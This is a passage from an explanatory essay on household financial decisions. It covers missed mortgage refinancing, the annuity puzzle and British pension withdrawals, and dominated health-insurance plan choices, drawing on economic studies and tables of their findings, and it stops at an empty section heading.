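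Plans to move could explain some of the rest. The rule already allows for a 10% chance of moving each year, but some people knew they would move within months. Keys and colleagues checked the same loans two years later, after rates had fallen as low as 3.35%. About 40% of the households that should have refinanced in 2010 were still in the same house, paying on time on the old loan. The other 60% had moved or refinanced, and the records don't show which. Even if all of that 60% had been planning to move, the households still on the old loan would make up about 8% of all those that seemed able to refinance.

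The median household in the 20% would have saved $160 a month, or about $45,000 over the remaining life of the loan. Keys and colleagues reduce this to about $11,500 by allowing for fees, tax, the chance of moving and the lower value of money that arrives later. That is still a lot of money to lose by avoiding some paperwork. The chance of moving and the delay greatly reduce the value of distant savings. With a 10% yearly chance of moving and a 5% discount rate, a dollar saved ten years from now is worth about 21 cents today, even before tax. The $80,000 in the earlier example is also a total over the life of the loan, so it overstates the loss in the same way.

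### Turning down a cheaper loan

A lender can make sure borrowers are eligible by approving them before it writes to them. The Chicago nonprofit whose clients Keys and colleagues surveyed did this three times.

| Offer | Households | New rate | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | 446 | 4.7% | 16% |
| July 2012 | 140 | 3.99% | 24.3% |
| May 2013 | 193 | 4% | 13% |

Borrowers needed no cash, because the lender added the fees to the new loan. The median household that did not respond in the first round would have saved $17,700 in interest over the life of the loan by accepting. The people who accepted had only somewhat more to gain. The recipients already had a relationship with the lender and had attended its counselling for homeowners.

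These samples are small and come from one city, but a similar pattern appeared among about 800,000 borrowers at a large American bank. Johnson, Meier and Toubia (2015), in *Money Left on the Kitchen Table*, studied refinancing offers that the bank sent from late 2011 to early 2013 under a government programme. Most borrowers could choose a version that changed only the interest rate, cutting it by 1.8 percentage points on average. The bank had approved them in advance and charged no fees, so keeping the old loan was worse in money terms.

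Only 16% applied after the first offer. Another 24% paid off their loan by May 2013 by refinancing later, switching to another lender or selling the house. The remaining 60% did neither, and the median borrower among them passed up savings worth $12,900 in today's money at a discount rate of 10% a year, or $19,900 at 4%.

Plans to move are a much weaker excuse for not applying here, because there are no fees to recover. A borrower who expects to leave in a year still comes out ahead after the first cheaper payment, as long as she doesn't mind the forms. Borrowers who thought they might move soon did apply less often. But anyone who had sold their home by May 2013 would have paid off the loan, so the 60% includes only people who were still paying the old rate, on average more than nine months after the first offer.

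### Is there a catch?

Some borrowers may have thought the offer was too good to be true. Johnson and colleagues surveyed some of the borrowers, asking questions such as whether there had to be "a catch" if their bank offered them a lower rate and whether refinancing had hidden costs. Borrowers who scored one standard deviation higher on suspicion were about 6 percentage points less likely to have applied. Skill with numbers and conscientiousness made no clear difference.

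The link between suspicion and ignoring the offer is a correlation from a survey. Only 2.3% of those invited responded, and fewer than half of them finished it. People who ignored the offer might also have become suspicious afterwards, to justify what they had done. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, making every borrower two standard deviations less suspicious would raise applications from 16% to a little under 30%, so most borrowers still wouldn't apply.

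The bank also tried to persuade borrowers who had not yet refinanced to do so, in three experiments with roughly 80,000 to 110,000 people each. It offered some borrowers gift cards worth $25, $50 or $100 for applying. It sent others a flier from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, vouching for the programme. It promised a third group $500 if the process took more than 30 days. The gift cards lowered applications slightly, from 12.4% to around 12%, and the flier and the promise made no measurable difference. Johnson and colleagues think the gift cards may have made people more suspicious, which is plausible, but the results would look much the same if most recipients had thrown the letter away.

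Johnson and colleagues infer that borrowers did read the offers, because bigger rate cuts generally brought in more applications. But applications never rose above 20%, so a minority who read their post could have produced this pattern. Applications fell for the largest cuts, perhaps because borrowers found the offers suspicious, or because those with the most to gain had ignored their mortgages the longest.

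Distrusting a bank's letter is not foolish, particularly a few years after a financial crisis. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that lenders took advantage of the programme by offering smaller rate cuts than they could have. A suspicious borrower was right to think that the bank was acting in its own interest, though wrong if she concluded that the loan had hidden fees. Either way, her refusal, like the choice of the yellow box in Bernheim's example, is some evidence of what she believed but very little evidence of how she values a lower payment.

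### Hassle or inattention?

The remaining explanations are that refinancing is more trouble than it is worth and that people don't notice the opportunity. Denmark is a good place to compare them because Danes can refinance a fixed-rate mortgage even if their credit has worsened or their house is worth less than the loan, provided they don't take out extra cash. They can also add the fees to the new loan. *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance* (Andersen, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) followed about 615,000 Danish households from 2009 to 2017. Four years after refinancing first became worthwhile, about half had still not done it. Hardly anyone was ineligible, so hidden ineligibility can't explain this.

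Hassle and inattention produce different patterns of refinancing over time. Someone who hates paperwork will pass up a small saving but reliably take a large one, while someone who isn't paying attention will miss both. A person with a fixed dislike of paperwork should never accept a smaller gain than one she has already turned down. Yet 35% of households that refinanced did so when the gain was smaller than it had been at some earlier date.

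Andersen and colleagues then fitted a series of models to the same decisions, and the results show how much an observer's conclusions can depend on assumptions about how people choose. The first model, the logit choice rule alone, fitted very badly and implied that borrowers barely respond to money. Near the threshold, a further rate saving of 0.1 percentage points raised the chance of refinancing by only 0.6 points. They next added a term for hassle, the same for everyone. Taken literally, the estimate meant that Danes would give up 457,602 kroner (about $69,000), nearly half the size of the average mortgage, to avoid filling in some forms.

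The model fitted much better when Andersen and colleagues replaced the hassle with a chance that a household isn't considering its mortgage at all in a given quarter, which they call being "asleep". In this version, an estimated 92% of households were asleep, and the rest responded about fifteen times as strongly to a saving as the first model had implied. When the model included both hassle and inattention, the estimated hassle fell to about $1,700 and 84% of households were asleep in any quarter.

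Johnson and colleagues quote a 1995 estimate by Richard Stanton that borrowers behave as if refinancing carried non-monetary costs averaging 34% of the remaining loan. A figure that large probably means the model behind it left something out.

Under the rule, households should have refinanced in 44% of the household-quarters that Andersen and colleagues observed, but in only 12% after they added a hassle cost of $1,700. So a reasonable dislike of the process might account for nearly three-quarters of the occasions when a household seemed to be missing out, mostly those with smaller gains. It explains much less well why people gave up large gains. Some of the estimated hassle may also reflect a mistake. The estimate is highest for middle-aged and wealthier people, whose time is probably worth more, but it would also include the habit of putting off chores that take effort now and bring benefits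 later.

Inattention had a different pattern and was more common among older, poorer and less educated households. In the fullest version of the model, the average household was inattentive 87% of the time, so it would take nearly two years to notice an opportunity to refinance. Andersen and colleagues infer inattention from behaviour rather than observing it directly, but internet searches for Danish refinancing terms did rise in the quarters when their model estimated that more households were paying attention.

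Delay cost the households an average of about 2,700 kroner ($400) a year in missed savings, or 0.58% of their income. For the poorest fifth, the loss was 1.18% of income. These sums are modest compared with the American estimates. They were also calculated with hindsight, over years when rates kept falling and some households that refinanced late got a better deal than those that refinanced promptly.

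### Refinancing too soon

Borrowers also refinance too early. *Why Do Borrowers Make Mortgage Refinancing Mistakes?* (Agarwal, Rosen and Yao, 2012) examined about 271,000 Americans who replaced one 30-year fixed-rate loan with another between 1998 and 2011 without taking out cash. By the formula, they should on average have waited for rates to fall 1.58 percentage points, but they refinanced after a fall of 1.21. In the published version of the study, 57% of them refinanced badly. Half of all the borrowers missed the best rate by at least half a point, mostly by accepting too small a cut. 17% waited too long, meaning that market rates had been lower in at least six earlier months, and 10% made both errors. In Denmark, about 18% of refinancings were too early by the formula.

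Some of these borrowers were probably following advice. Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson found that none of 25 leading personal finance books and websites discussed the value of waiting for rates to fall further. Most recommended some form of the break-even rule, which leads even borrowers who follow it carefully to refinance too early.

Refinancing early is weaker evidence of a mistake than ignoring a cheaper loan that costs nothing to take out, because whether it counts as a mistake depends more on the formula's assumptions. Agarwal, Driscoll and Laibson assume that borrowers don't mind risk and that mortgage rates are as likely to rise as to fall. A borrower who does mind risk might sensibly take a smaller saving now and stop worrying about rates. A household short of cash may also want a new 30-year loan because it spreads the debt over a longer period, which lowers the monthly payment.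 These reasons can justify many refinancings where the rate cut fell just short of the formula's threshold, but they are weaker reasons for paying several thousand dollars in fees to cut a rate by a quarter of a point.

People seem to improve a little with experience, even with a decision this rare. Among the borrowers whom Agarwal, Rosen and Yao studied, 4,882 refinanced a second time. They missed the best rate by 0.53 points on average, compared with 0.60 for people refinancing once, and their delays averaged 2.3 months instead of 2.7. They also had higher incomes and credit scores, which could explain the difference, but these same borrowers did better on their second refinancing than on their first. Most of the error remained, however, and the study leaves out everyone who never refinanced, who may have had the most to learn.

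### Paying too much from the start

Borrowers can lose money when they first take out a mortgage, before refinancing is a question, by accepting a worse loan than they could have had. Keys and colleagues cite an estimate by Susan Woodward and Robert Hall that Americans lose about $1,000 on average by not shopping effectively for a mortgage broker, though the amount varies widely between borrowers. Neil Bhutta, Andreas Fuster and Aurel Hizmo also argue that borrowers pay excessive fees because they don't look for cheaper loans. This fits the earlier finding that many home buyers seriously consider only one lender.

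Hassle is a more plausible explanation here than it was for refinancing, because $1,000 is less than the $1,700 that Danes seem willing to forgo to avoid doing it. But asking a second broker for a quote takes much less effort than replacing a mortgage. A borrower also has to know that prices vary before she can decide that comparing them isn't worth her time.

Some borrowers also misunderstand the loan they choose. Andersen and colleagues cite survey evidence from Brian Bucks and Karen Pence that Americans with adjustable-rate mortgages, whose interest rate moves with the market, often didn't know how far their rate could change. Such a borrower may look comfortable with a risk she doesn't know about.

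American lenders also offer "points", which let a borrower pay more upfront for a lower rate. If $2,000 buys a rate cut worth $500 a year, the borrower needs to keep the loan for four years to break even, ignoring tax and interest. Points should therefore attract people who plan to stay and put off people who expect to move or refinance soon, so a lender can learn about borrowers' plans from what they pick. *Systematic Mistakes of Borrowers in the Mortgage Markets* (Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao, 2015) found that people who bought points lost about $700 on average, because borrowers overestimate how long they will keep the loan. Buyers of points were also older and less educated than other borrowers, and more likely to make mistakes when refinancing. Their choice may well show how long they expected to keep the mortgage, but that expectation was often wrong.

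## What does the refusal to buy annuities show?

Few people choose to buy a life annuity, although standard economic models imply that many should. They may have good reasons to refuse, or they may be unable to work out what an annuity is worth. An observer can tell that a mortgage is too expensive by comparing it with a cheaper one, but choices about retirement income are harder to judge, because the best one depends on how long a person will live, whether she wants to leave money behind and how much she would mind running short at ninety.

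### How survivors earn more

Someone who lives off her own savings has to guess how long she will need them. She may run out if she spends freely, or die with most of the money unspent if she is careful. An annuity removes the need to guess by pooling her savings with other people's.

Suppose 100 people aged 80 each put $10,000 into a fund that earns 3% for a year, and agree that only those still alive at the end will share it. The fund grows to $1,030,000. If five people die, each of the 95 survivors receives $10,842, compared with $10,300 from a savings account paying the same interest. The extra $542 comes from the money of those who died. This extra amount is larger at older ages, because a larger share of members die each year.

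| Age | Deaths among 100 members | Each survivor receives | Survivor's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | $10,404 | 4.0% |
| 80 | 5 | $10,842 | 8.4% |
| 90 | 15 | $12,118 | 21.2% |

An insurer spreads this extra return over the buyer's life and pays her a level income. The actuarial value of that income is the expected present value of the payments, given her chance of living to receive each one. Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Constraints on Valuing Annuities*, calculated that $100 a month for life, rising with inflation, had a median actuarial value of $16,855 for the Americans they surveyed, at an interest rate of 3%. At that price, $100,000 would buy about $590 a month. A 65-year-old who invested the $100,000 herself at 3% and wanted it to last until she was 100 could spend only about $380 a month. A real insurer would offer less than $590, to cover its costs and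 make a profit.

### The annuity puzzle

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari showed that, under certain conditions, a person should put all her wealth into annuities. She must have no wish to leave money to anyone, and annuities must cost no more than their actuarial value. She must also discount the future at a constant rate, and her enjoyment of one year's spending must not depend on what she spent in other years. Annuities are then the better choice because, as the table shows, the pooled fund pays her more than the savings account if she lives, and she has no use for the money in either if she dies.

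In 2005, Thomas Davidoff, Jeffrey Brown and Peter Diamond showed that buying only annuities is still best under more general conditions, as long as the person doesn't want to leave a bequest and markets are complete. Complete markets would offer an annuity to match any pattern of spending she might want, including higher payments in years when she needed nursing care. The basic argument holds even if the price isn't exactly fair. An insurer could keep $400 of the 80-year-old survivor's extra $542, and she would still do better than with a savings account.

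Voluntary annuity markets are small in most countries. British savers bought 100,144 annuities in the year to March 2026, while they drew on 1,047,008 pension plans for the first time, according to Actuarial Post's *£91bn taken from pensions in 2025/26 as annuity sales rise*. Americans can increase their lifelong income without buying an annuity, by waiting until 70 to claim Social Security, the state pension. Only about 3% do, according to *Behavioral Impediments to Valuing Annuities* (Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues, 2019). Economists call the difference between theory and behaviour the annuity puzzle.

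### Good reasons to refuse

A person who wants to leave money to her children has a reason to refuse an annuity, because a standard one pays nothing after she dies. She might still buy one with part of her savings to protect herself, and keep the rest for them.

Medical and care costs are another reason not to buy an annuity. A retiree who has spent most of her savings on one may be unable to pay a large bill, and a serious diagnosis both raises her costs and shortens the time she can expect to receive payments. But she could save some of the annuity income for later bills. Kim Peijnenburg, Theo Nijman and Bas Werker found that this works well unless a large expense comes soon after the purchase and she has no other savings. In their analysis, medical costs can therefore explain why people hold few annuities early in retirement, but not why so many older people never buy one.

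Many people also have a good deal of lifelong income already. The Americans whom Brown and colleagues surveyed in 2011 could expect an average of $1,395 a month from Social Security, which may be enough to rule out destitution at 95. A married couple can partly insure each other, since the survivor keeps whatever the other didn't spend. Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes, pays for nursing homes once residents have little money left. John Laitner, Dan Silverman and Dmitriy Stolyarov argue that Medicaid already acts as insurance against a long life for poorer and middle-class people.

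Price can put off a well-informed buyer too, because people who expect to live long are keener on annuities. Suppose half of all retirees will live 15 more years and half will live 25, and the retirees know which group they are in but the insurer doesn't. Ignoring interest, an income of $1,000 a year costs the insurer $15,000 for the first group and $25,000 for the second. If everyone bought, the insurer could break even by charging $20,000. But at that price many in the first group would stay away, and the insurer would have to raise the price towards $25,000 to avoid a loss. Someone in poor health would then have good reason to refuse to pay $25,000 for payments worth $15,000.

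Finally, the buyer can't undo the purchase. She has to trust a company to keep paying for perhaps thirty years, and inflation can erode the value of fixed payments.

Several economists have reproduced the low demand for annuities by combining these reasons, most often care costs and bequests. Depending on their assumptions, models recommend anything from no annuities at all to nothing but annuities. Low take-up alone therefore doesn't prove that people are making a mistake. It doesn't show what they want either, because a woman who dies with $200,000 in the bank may have meant it for her children or for a nursing home, or may never have thought about annuities. (Some economists have written survey questions to tell the first two apart.)

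### Two prices for the same income

Brown and colleagues tested whether each person's answers were consistent with each other, so they didn't need to know how much annuity income each person should have. A woman with a heart condition and three children may rightly value lifelong income less than a healthy woman without children does. But each should value a small increase in that income at about the same amount as a decrease of the same size.

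In the summer of 2011, Brown and colleagues surveyed 2,112 American adults online twice, at least two weeks apart. They asked respondents to imagine trading $100 a month of Social Security for a single payment. They chose Social Security because most Americans know that it lasts for life, and because it rises with inflation and involves no private insurer. Respondents first saw one lump sum, such as $20,000, and then higher or lower ones depending on their answers, to narrow down the amount they would accept. The lump sum would always be paid at a later date, so that the appeal of immediate cash would not affect the answers.

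The median respondent wanted $13,750 to give up $100 a month but would pay only $3,000 to gain it. Those amounts equal nearly eleven and a half years and two and a half years of payments, respectively. The actuarial value was $16,855, which would last about 18 years in an account earning 3% if someone withdrew $100 a month.

People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Brown and colleagues tested for this by asking each question in two versions, one without the option of keeping the present benefit.

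| Question | Choice | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, with no change allowed | Receive a lump sum and lose $100 a month, or keep the present benefit | $13,750 |
| Selling, with no change ruled out | Receive a lump sum, or gain $100 a month | $12,500 |
| Buying, with no change allowed | Pay a lump sum and gain $100 a month, or keep the present benefit | $3,000 |
| Buying, with no change ruled out | Pay a lump sum, or lose $100 a month | $3,000 |

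If attachment to the present benefit caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk or reversed when respondents couldn't simply keep that benefit. In the last row, paying is the only way to avoid a cut, so people attached to their benefit should have offered more, but they offered the same $3,000. Lack of cash doesn't explain the low offers either, since for 91% of respondents it was not the reason they declined to pay.

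People who asked the most to sell a lifelong income tended to offer slightly less than others to buy one. The correlation between buying and selling prices was -0.11 when respondents could keep their present benefit and -0.15 when they couldn't. If people knew roughly what the income was worth to them, those who asked more to sell it should also have offered more to buy it. Some people may hate handing over a large sum, which both buying questions require, but that wouldn't explain the negative correlation. Brown and colleagues suggest that people who can't value an annuity protect themselves by trading only when the deal looks exceptionally good. That is a sensible way to avoid being cheated, but it means that a refusal to buy is very weak evidence of how much the person would benefit from the income.

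Some individual answers are hard to justify in any circumstances. About 5% of respondents would pay no more than $1,500 for an income of $100 a month, even though they would get their money back in 15 months. More than 6% would not sell that income for less than $200,000, although interest of 0.6% a year on that sum would replace it without reducing the principal.

The gap was smaller among people who were better with numbers. One test asked respondents to complete sequences such as 7, 8, blank, 10. Respondents who scored one standard deviation higher had a ratio between their two prices that was about 27% smaller, even after Brown and colleagues controlled for education and financial knowledge. People over 65 had larger gaps than younger people, although they were closest to the real decision and many were already drawing the benefit.

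The first lump sum shown on the screen also influenced people's prices. A first figure 10% higher raised the selling price by about 9% among the fifth of respondents with the lowest combined scores for numeracy, education and financial knowledge, but had no clear effect among the top fifth. In a real sale, the provider usually names the first figure.

These numbers come from the working paper that Brown and colleagues issued in 2013 and revised in October 2014. In the version published in 2017, they again report that selling prices far exceed buying prices, that the two are negatively correlated, and that the gap is larger among people with weaker numerical skills.

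### Would people take more care with real money?

Respondents had nothing at stake, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have made less effort and had less reason to seek help than in a real decision. Carelessness probably explains some of the spread in their answers. But the two selling prices they gave, two weeks apart, had a correlation of 0.31, which random clicking would not produce. The order of the options on the screen also made no difference. In the Nairobi experiment, a bonus worth a month's income hardly improved most answers, which gives little reason to think that effort alone would close a tenfold gap.

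A survey does have one advantage over sales records, because it can collect both a buying price and a selling price from the same person. In a real sale, a person usually sees one price and either buys or sells, so sales records could not have shown that the same woman would ask $13,750 to sell and pay $3,000 to buy.

The results show that many people can't put a consistent value on an annuity, which would also make some buyers pay too much. They don't show that people would be better off with more annuities. The researchers say they have not explained why average valuations are low. Brown was a trustee of TIAA, a large American provider of annuities and pensions.

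### Complexity and wording

People with weaker numerical skills may differ in other ways, so the link with numeracy can't show that difficulty causes the gap. To test whether it does, Brown and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2016, in which about 4,000 Americans advised an imaginary Mr. Jones. He is 60, single and childless, and will retire at 65 with $100,000 in savings. Doctors have told him that he will almost certainly live to 75 and almost certainly not past 85.

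Respondents advised Mr. Jones to sell $100 a month for a median of $16,250 but to buy it for only $4,750, when its actuarial value was roughly $15,000. The description rules out several good reasons to refuse an annuity, because respondents were not protecting their own children and had no private knowledge of Mr. Jones's health.

Brown and colleagues made the problem harder for some respondents. They gave one group a much wider range of possible lifespans for Mr. Jones, from a 20% chance of dying before 70 to a 10% chance of reaching 95. They gave another group irrelevant details about Social Security rules. These changes raised the ratio between the higher and lower price by 14%. The wider range of lifespans changes what an annuity is worth, but it should move the buying and selling prices together. The result is somewhat fragile, because it weakened or disappeared in half of their checks.

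Another change made people more consistent. Before giving advice, half the respondents read a story in which an adviser explained that retirees who spend their savings quickly may run out, while those who spend slowly may die before they can enjoy the money. The story didn't recommend an annuity, but it reduced the ratio between the two prices by about 13%, mainly by raising the price at which people advised Mr. Jones to buy. This finding held up well in the checks. Brown and colleagues think that people normally judge an annuity separately from how to spend their savings, a habit called narrow choice bracketing, and that the story led them to consider the two together.

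Neither change came close to removing the inconsistency. The average respondent who read the story still gave a higher price about eight times the lower one. Brown and colleagues estimated that the two prices would meet at about $12,000 if they simplified the problem enough, or at about $17,000 if they strengthened the message enough. The actuarial value lies between the two. These estimates suggest that people who understood annuities might value them fairly highly. But the estimates assume effects five to eight times as strong as those the experiment produced, so they are closer to guesses than measurements.

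The wording of an offer also affects how attractive an annuity seems. In 2008 Brown, Jeffrey Kling, Sendhil Mullainathan and Marian Wrobel published an internet survey that described annuities and other financial products in terms of either spending or investment. For example, a seller can present the same contract as $590 a month to spend for as long as you live, or as a $100,000 investment that is worth nothing when you die. Respondents found annuities much more attractive when the description was about spending.

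The two descriptions draw attention to different risks. An annuity described as an investment looks like a gamble on living a long time, but for someone thinking about what she will live on, it removes a gamble, because her income no longer depends on how long she lives. Most people save in order to spend, so the second description seems closer to their interests. Even so, as Brown and colleagues point out, higher demand under one description doesn't prove that people chose better. Some may have had no settled view of annuities and formed one from the question.

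### Public employees and soldiers

When Oregon's public employees retire, they can take their whole pension as a life annuity, or take a smaller annuity with a lump sum. Chalmers and Reuter (2009), in *How Do Retirees Value Life Annuities?*, found that 85% took the full annuity, so people don't reject annuities everywhere. But the full annuity was also a very good deal. According to *Is Retiree Demand for Life Annuities Rational?*, an earlier draft of the study, the extra income it provided was worth 1.5 times the lump sum for the median retiree.

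The pension scheme's rules make the annuity a better deal for some retirees than for others, in ways that are easy to miss. If retirees were comparing values, more of them should have taken the annuity when it was worth more. Chalmers and Reuter found little sign of this, and in the earlier draft people were actually more likely to take the lump sum when it cost them more. They were also more likely to take the lump sum after share prices had risen. The published study covers 32,000 retirees, so a small sample doesn't explain these results. Most retirees took the more valuable option, but their choices are weak evidence of how much they value it, because many would apparently have made the same choice at a worse price.

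In the early 1990s the American armed forces offered people money to leave, either as a lump sum or as yearly payments. The payments ran for a fixed number of years, so they didn't insure anyone against a long life. In *The Personal Discount Rate*, Pleeter and Warner (2001) used the decisions of more than 65,000 people who left to estimate how heavily they discounted the future. The yearly payments were the better deal for anyone with a discount rate below about 17%, a rate at which a dollar due in ten years is worth 21 cents today. Most people still took the lump sum, which saved the government $1.7 billion.

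If this rate reflected a lasting preference, the leavers should have been willing to borrow at 15% to pay for a holiday, and almost no pension would have seemed worth saving for. Some probably had better reasons to want cash, since they were about to lose their military pay and might have needed to move house, retrain or clear expensive debts.

A later choice gave much lower rates. The armed forces offered personnel in their fifteenth year of service $30,000 immediately if they accepted a smaller pension. *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness* (Simon, Warner and Pleeter, 2015) used their decisions to estimate discount rates of about 7% for enlisted personnel and 2% to 4.3% for officers. At 7%, a dollar due in ten years is worth 51 cents, more than twice as much as at 17%. The two sets of estimates are not directly comparable, because these were different people in a different decade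 and they had years to prepare for retirement. But someone with data from only one programme could easily mistake the effect of its circumstances for soldiers' patience.

### Britain after the pension freedoms

Britain used to require many people with private pension savings to buy an annuity. The government announced the end of that requirement in 2014, and since April 2015 savers have been able to take their money in almost any way they like. Lanyon's *Pension withdrawals surge to £91 billion* gives the latest figures from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), for the year to March 2026. Savers fully cashed in nearly half of the plans they accessed for the first time that year. They moved another 38% into drawdown, which means leaving the money invested and withdrawing it when they choose. They bought only about one annuity for every ten plans first accessed.

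These figures exaggerate the rejection of annuities. Most of the plans that savers cashed in held less than £10,000, and at a rate of 7% a pot of that size would buy less than £60 a month. The FCA's *Retirement income market data 2024/25* also explains that the figures count plans, and many people have several. Someone who cashes in four small pots and buys an annuity with the largest one would count as four refusals and one purchase. Drawdown isn't necessarily a refusal either, because people in drawdown can still buy an annuity later. The Association of British Insurers has noticed more people doing so at older ages, according to GB News' *Pension WIN as retirees snap up £80,000 annuities*.

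British savers seem to respond to price. Annuities became much better value as interest rates rose, and annual sales grew from 59,163 in the year to March 2023 to 100,144 in the year to March 2026. The former pensions minister Steve Webb attributes the revival partly to better rates and partly to the government's plan to charge inheritance tax on unspent pensions, which weakens one of the good reasons for keeping a pot intact. The same tax plans make withdrawals harder to interpret. Withdrawals rose by 22% to £91.2 billion in the latest year, and pension firms told Professional Pensions, in *FCA figures reveal surge in pension withdrawals over past two years* (2026), that fear of tax changes had driven the surge. A withdrawal made for that reason does not show that the saver prefers cash to an income.

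More worryingly, savers withdrew more than 8% a year from around half of the plans in drawdown. A 65-year-old who takes 8% of her original pot each year, while the rest grows by 3%, will run out at about 81. She may have other pensions, or be emptying a small pot on purpose, and we can't tell which from the data. But savers now enter drawdown without regulated advice in almost half of cases, up from about a quarter when the FCA began collecting the figures. Brearley (2026), in *Demand for annuities rises but absence of advice a concern, experts warn*, reports that more than half of annuity purchases are also made without regulated advice or guidance. Buying an annuity therefore isn't good evidence of an informed choice either.

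Inertia also works against annuities in Britain, because savers have to arrange them themselves. Monika Bütler and Federica Teppa found that far more people took an annuity in Swiss pension plans where it was the default than where the default was a lump sum, though only one plan had a lump-sum default. British savers currently have no default that turns their pot into a pension, as Tapper (2026) complains in *The FCA show once again that pension freedom does not work*. The Pension Schemes Act will introduce one, but he doesn't expect it before 2029. Savers who then opt out will give much better evidence that they don't want a regular income than the millions who have never arranged one.

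## What do insurance choices show?

Some insurance choices are much easier to judge than a refusal to buy an annuity. An American employer may offer two health plans that cover the same care from the same doctors and differ only in cost, and one may cost an employee more than the other no matter how ill she gets. If she chooses the costlier plan, an observer can suspect a mistake without knowing anything about her health or her attitude to risk.

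The premium is what a customer pays for a policy, whether or not anything goes wrong. The deductible is the part of a loss she pays herself before the insurer pays anything. Most health plans also have an out-of-pocket maximum, which is the most she can pay for covered care in a year, not counting the premium.

### Which losses are worth insuring?

Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, because they have costs and want a profit. Their customers therefore lose money on average in exchange for less risk. In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow worked out which policy a risk-averse buyer should choose if the premium depends only on the policy's expected payout. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out his answer, which is full cover above a deductible, so that the buyer bears small losses and insures against large ones.

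To put numbers on this, economists often describe how well off someone with wealth W is by the formula

U(W) = W^(1 - γ) / (1 - γ)

where γ, called relative risk aversion, is higher for more cautious people. (When γ is 1, U is the logarithm of W.) Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, a lecture course at MIT, imagines someone who will end up with either $50,000 or $100,000, with equal chances. If her γ is 1, she would swap the gamble for a certain $70,711. If it is 30, she would accept $51,209, barely more than the worst outcome. Economists often assume values between 0 and 2, because those fit how people behave when a lot is at stake.

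Now take a woman with a γ of 1 and $400,000, including a house worth $300,000.

| Risk | Average loss | Most she should pay for full cover |
|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of losing $500 | $20 | $20.01 |
| 1% chance of losing $300,000 | $3,000 | about $5,500 |

An insurer that adds 30% to the average loss would charge $26 for the first policy and $3,900 for the second. She should refuse the first and buy the second.

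### Paying $528 to save $250

In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered 48 health plans. The plans differed only in premium and in how they split the cost of care between employee and insurer, including a choice of four deductibles. The firm had set premiums so that nearly every plan with a lower deductible cost employees more overall, however much care they used, than an otherwise identical plan with a higher one.

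In one case, cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $750 added $528 to the yearly premium.

| Cost of the employee's care in the year | Most the lower deductible can save her | Least she loses overall |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $528 |
| $900 | $150 | $378 |
| $1,000 or more | $250 | $278 |

She loses money in every row, so no degree of caution can justify the choice. The loss is smaller after tax, because employees pay these premiums out of untaxed income. But even an employee with large medical bills would need a tax rate above 53% to break even.

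Of these employees, 61% chose a dominated plan. After Bhargava and colleagues allowed for tax, the figure was still 55%. Choosing a dominated plan cost employees an average of $372 a year, and lower-paid employees were more likely to do it.

Someone who is short of cash might have a reason to pay higher premiums for a lower deductible, because premiums are spread evenly across paychecks while a deductible can arrive as a single bill in January. Ericson and Sydnor (2018), in *Liquidity Constraints and the Value of Insurance*, show that people who can't easily borrow may rationally prefer different contracts. But in the example above, borrowing the extra $250 for a year at 25% interest would cost about $63, much less than the employee's minimum loss of $278. Leive, Friedberg and Davis (2024), in *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance*, studied a large public university where most employees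 also chose dominated plans. They estimated that being short of cash could explain only 5% to 10% of those choices.

### Clearer information

Bhargava and colleagues used hypothetical choices to test whether employees had given up on comparing the 48 plans on offer. A simpler menu did little to help, but explaining the financial consequences of each plan cut the share choosing a dominated plan from 48% to 18%. Most people who chose the lower deductible apparently didn't want it at that price, but they hadn't understood how the premium and the deductible combined.

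Leive and colleagues ran a similar test with a less encouraging result. Showing university employees a bar chart of each plan's financial costs made them only 17% less likely to choose a dominated plan. The employees who changed their minds after seeing the chart were more likely to be in a dominated plan in real life, which suggests that confusion explains some of the real choices too. Many others stuck with the dominated plan, and they were more willing to pay a higher premium to avoid thinking about the cost each time they needed care.

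That may be a real preference. An employee who puts off seeing a doctor whenever she has to pay might be healthier with a low deductible. The two experiments suggest that misunderstanding accounts for a large share of dominated choices but not all of them, and that share varies widely with the setting or the explanation.

### How common are dominated plans?

The firm with 48 plans offered an unusual amount of choice, but its pricing was not unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, used a national survey of employers to examine firms that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of medical needs. Choosing it would typically save an employee more than $500 a year, often with no increase in risk.

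The employers may not have meant to trap anyone. Liu and Sydnor suggest that they pass on the difference in average cost between the two plans. Suppose members cost an average of $8,000 in the low-deductible plan and $5,000 in the high-deductible plan, mostly because healthier people choose high deductibles. If the firm charges the $3,000 difference in premiums, employees pay $3,000 for extra cover that might save them $1,500 at most. Much of the price difference reflects who joined each plan, so an employee who assumes the more expensive plan offers more protection will often be wrong.

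At the university, a couple in 2015 could pay $2,904 for a plan with a $500 deductible, or $360 for one with a $4,000 deductible. The university also put $1,500 into a health savings account for anyone who chose the high-deductible plan. A couple who chose that plan started $4,044 ahead, and their deductible was only $3,500 higher. Employees who didn't choose it paid an average of $1,700 more a year for health insurance.

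Leive and colleagues also checked whether these employees made mistakes with other benefits. The university added 50 cents to every dollar employees put into one of its retirement accounts, up to a limit. Over a third contributed nothing, and employees in a dominated health plan were 29% more likely to contribute nothing than those who had avoided one. People who made both mistakes gave up more than $7,000 in retirement savings over four years, assuming they would have saved the money wasted on premiums.

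No single preference easily explains both choices. Someone who wants as much take-home pay as possible might skip the retirement account, but she would also choose the cheaper health plan. A shortage of cash is a more plausible explanation. Employees who doubted they could find $2,000 in an emergency were more than twice as likely to make both choices. But the link shrank by about half when Leive and colleagues accounted for how well people understood money and their benefits.

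The overlap seems to extend to mortgages. Leive and colleagues cite Jørring's finding that people who pay late fees to their bank are also more likely to miss a good chance to refinance. An observer therefore can't assume that a person's errors in different decisions will cancel out.

### $100 a year to avoid a $500 bill

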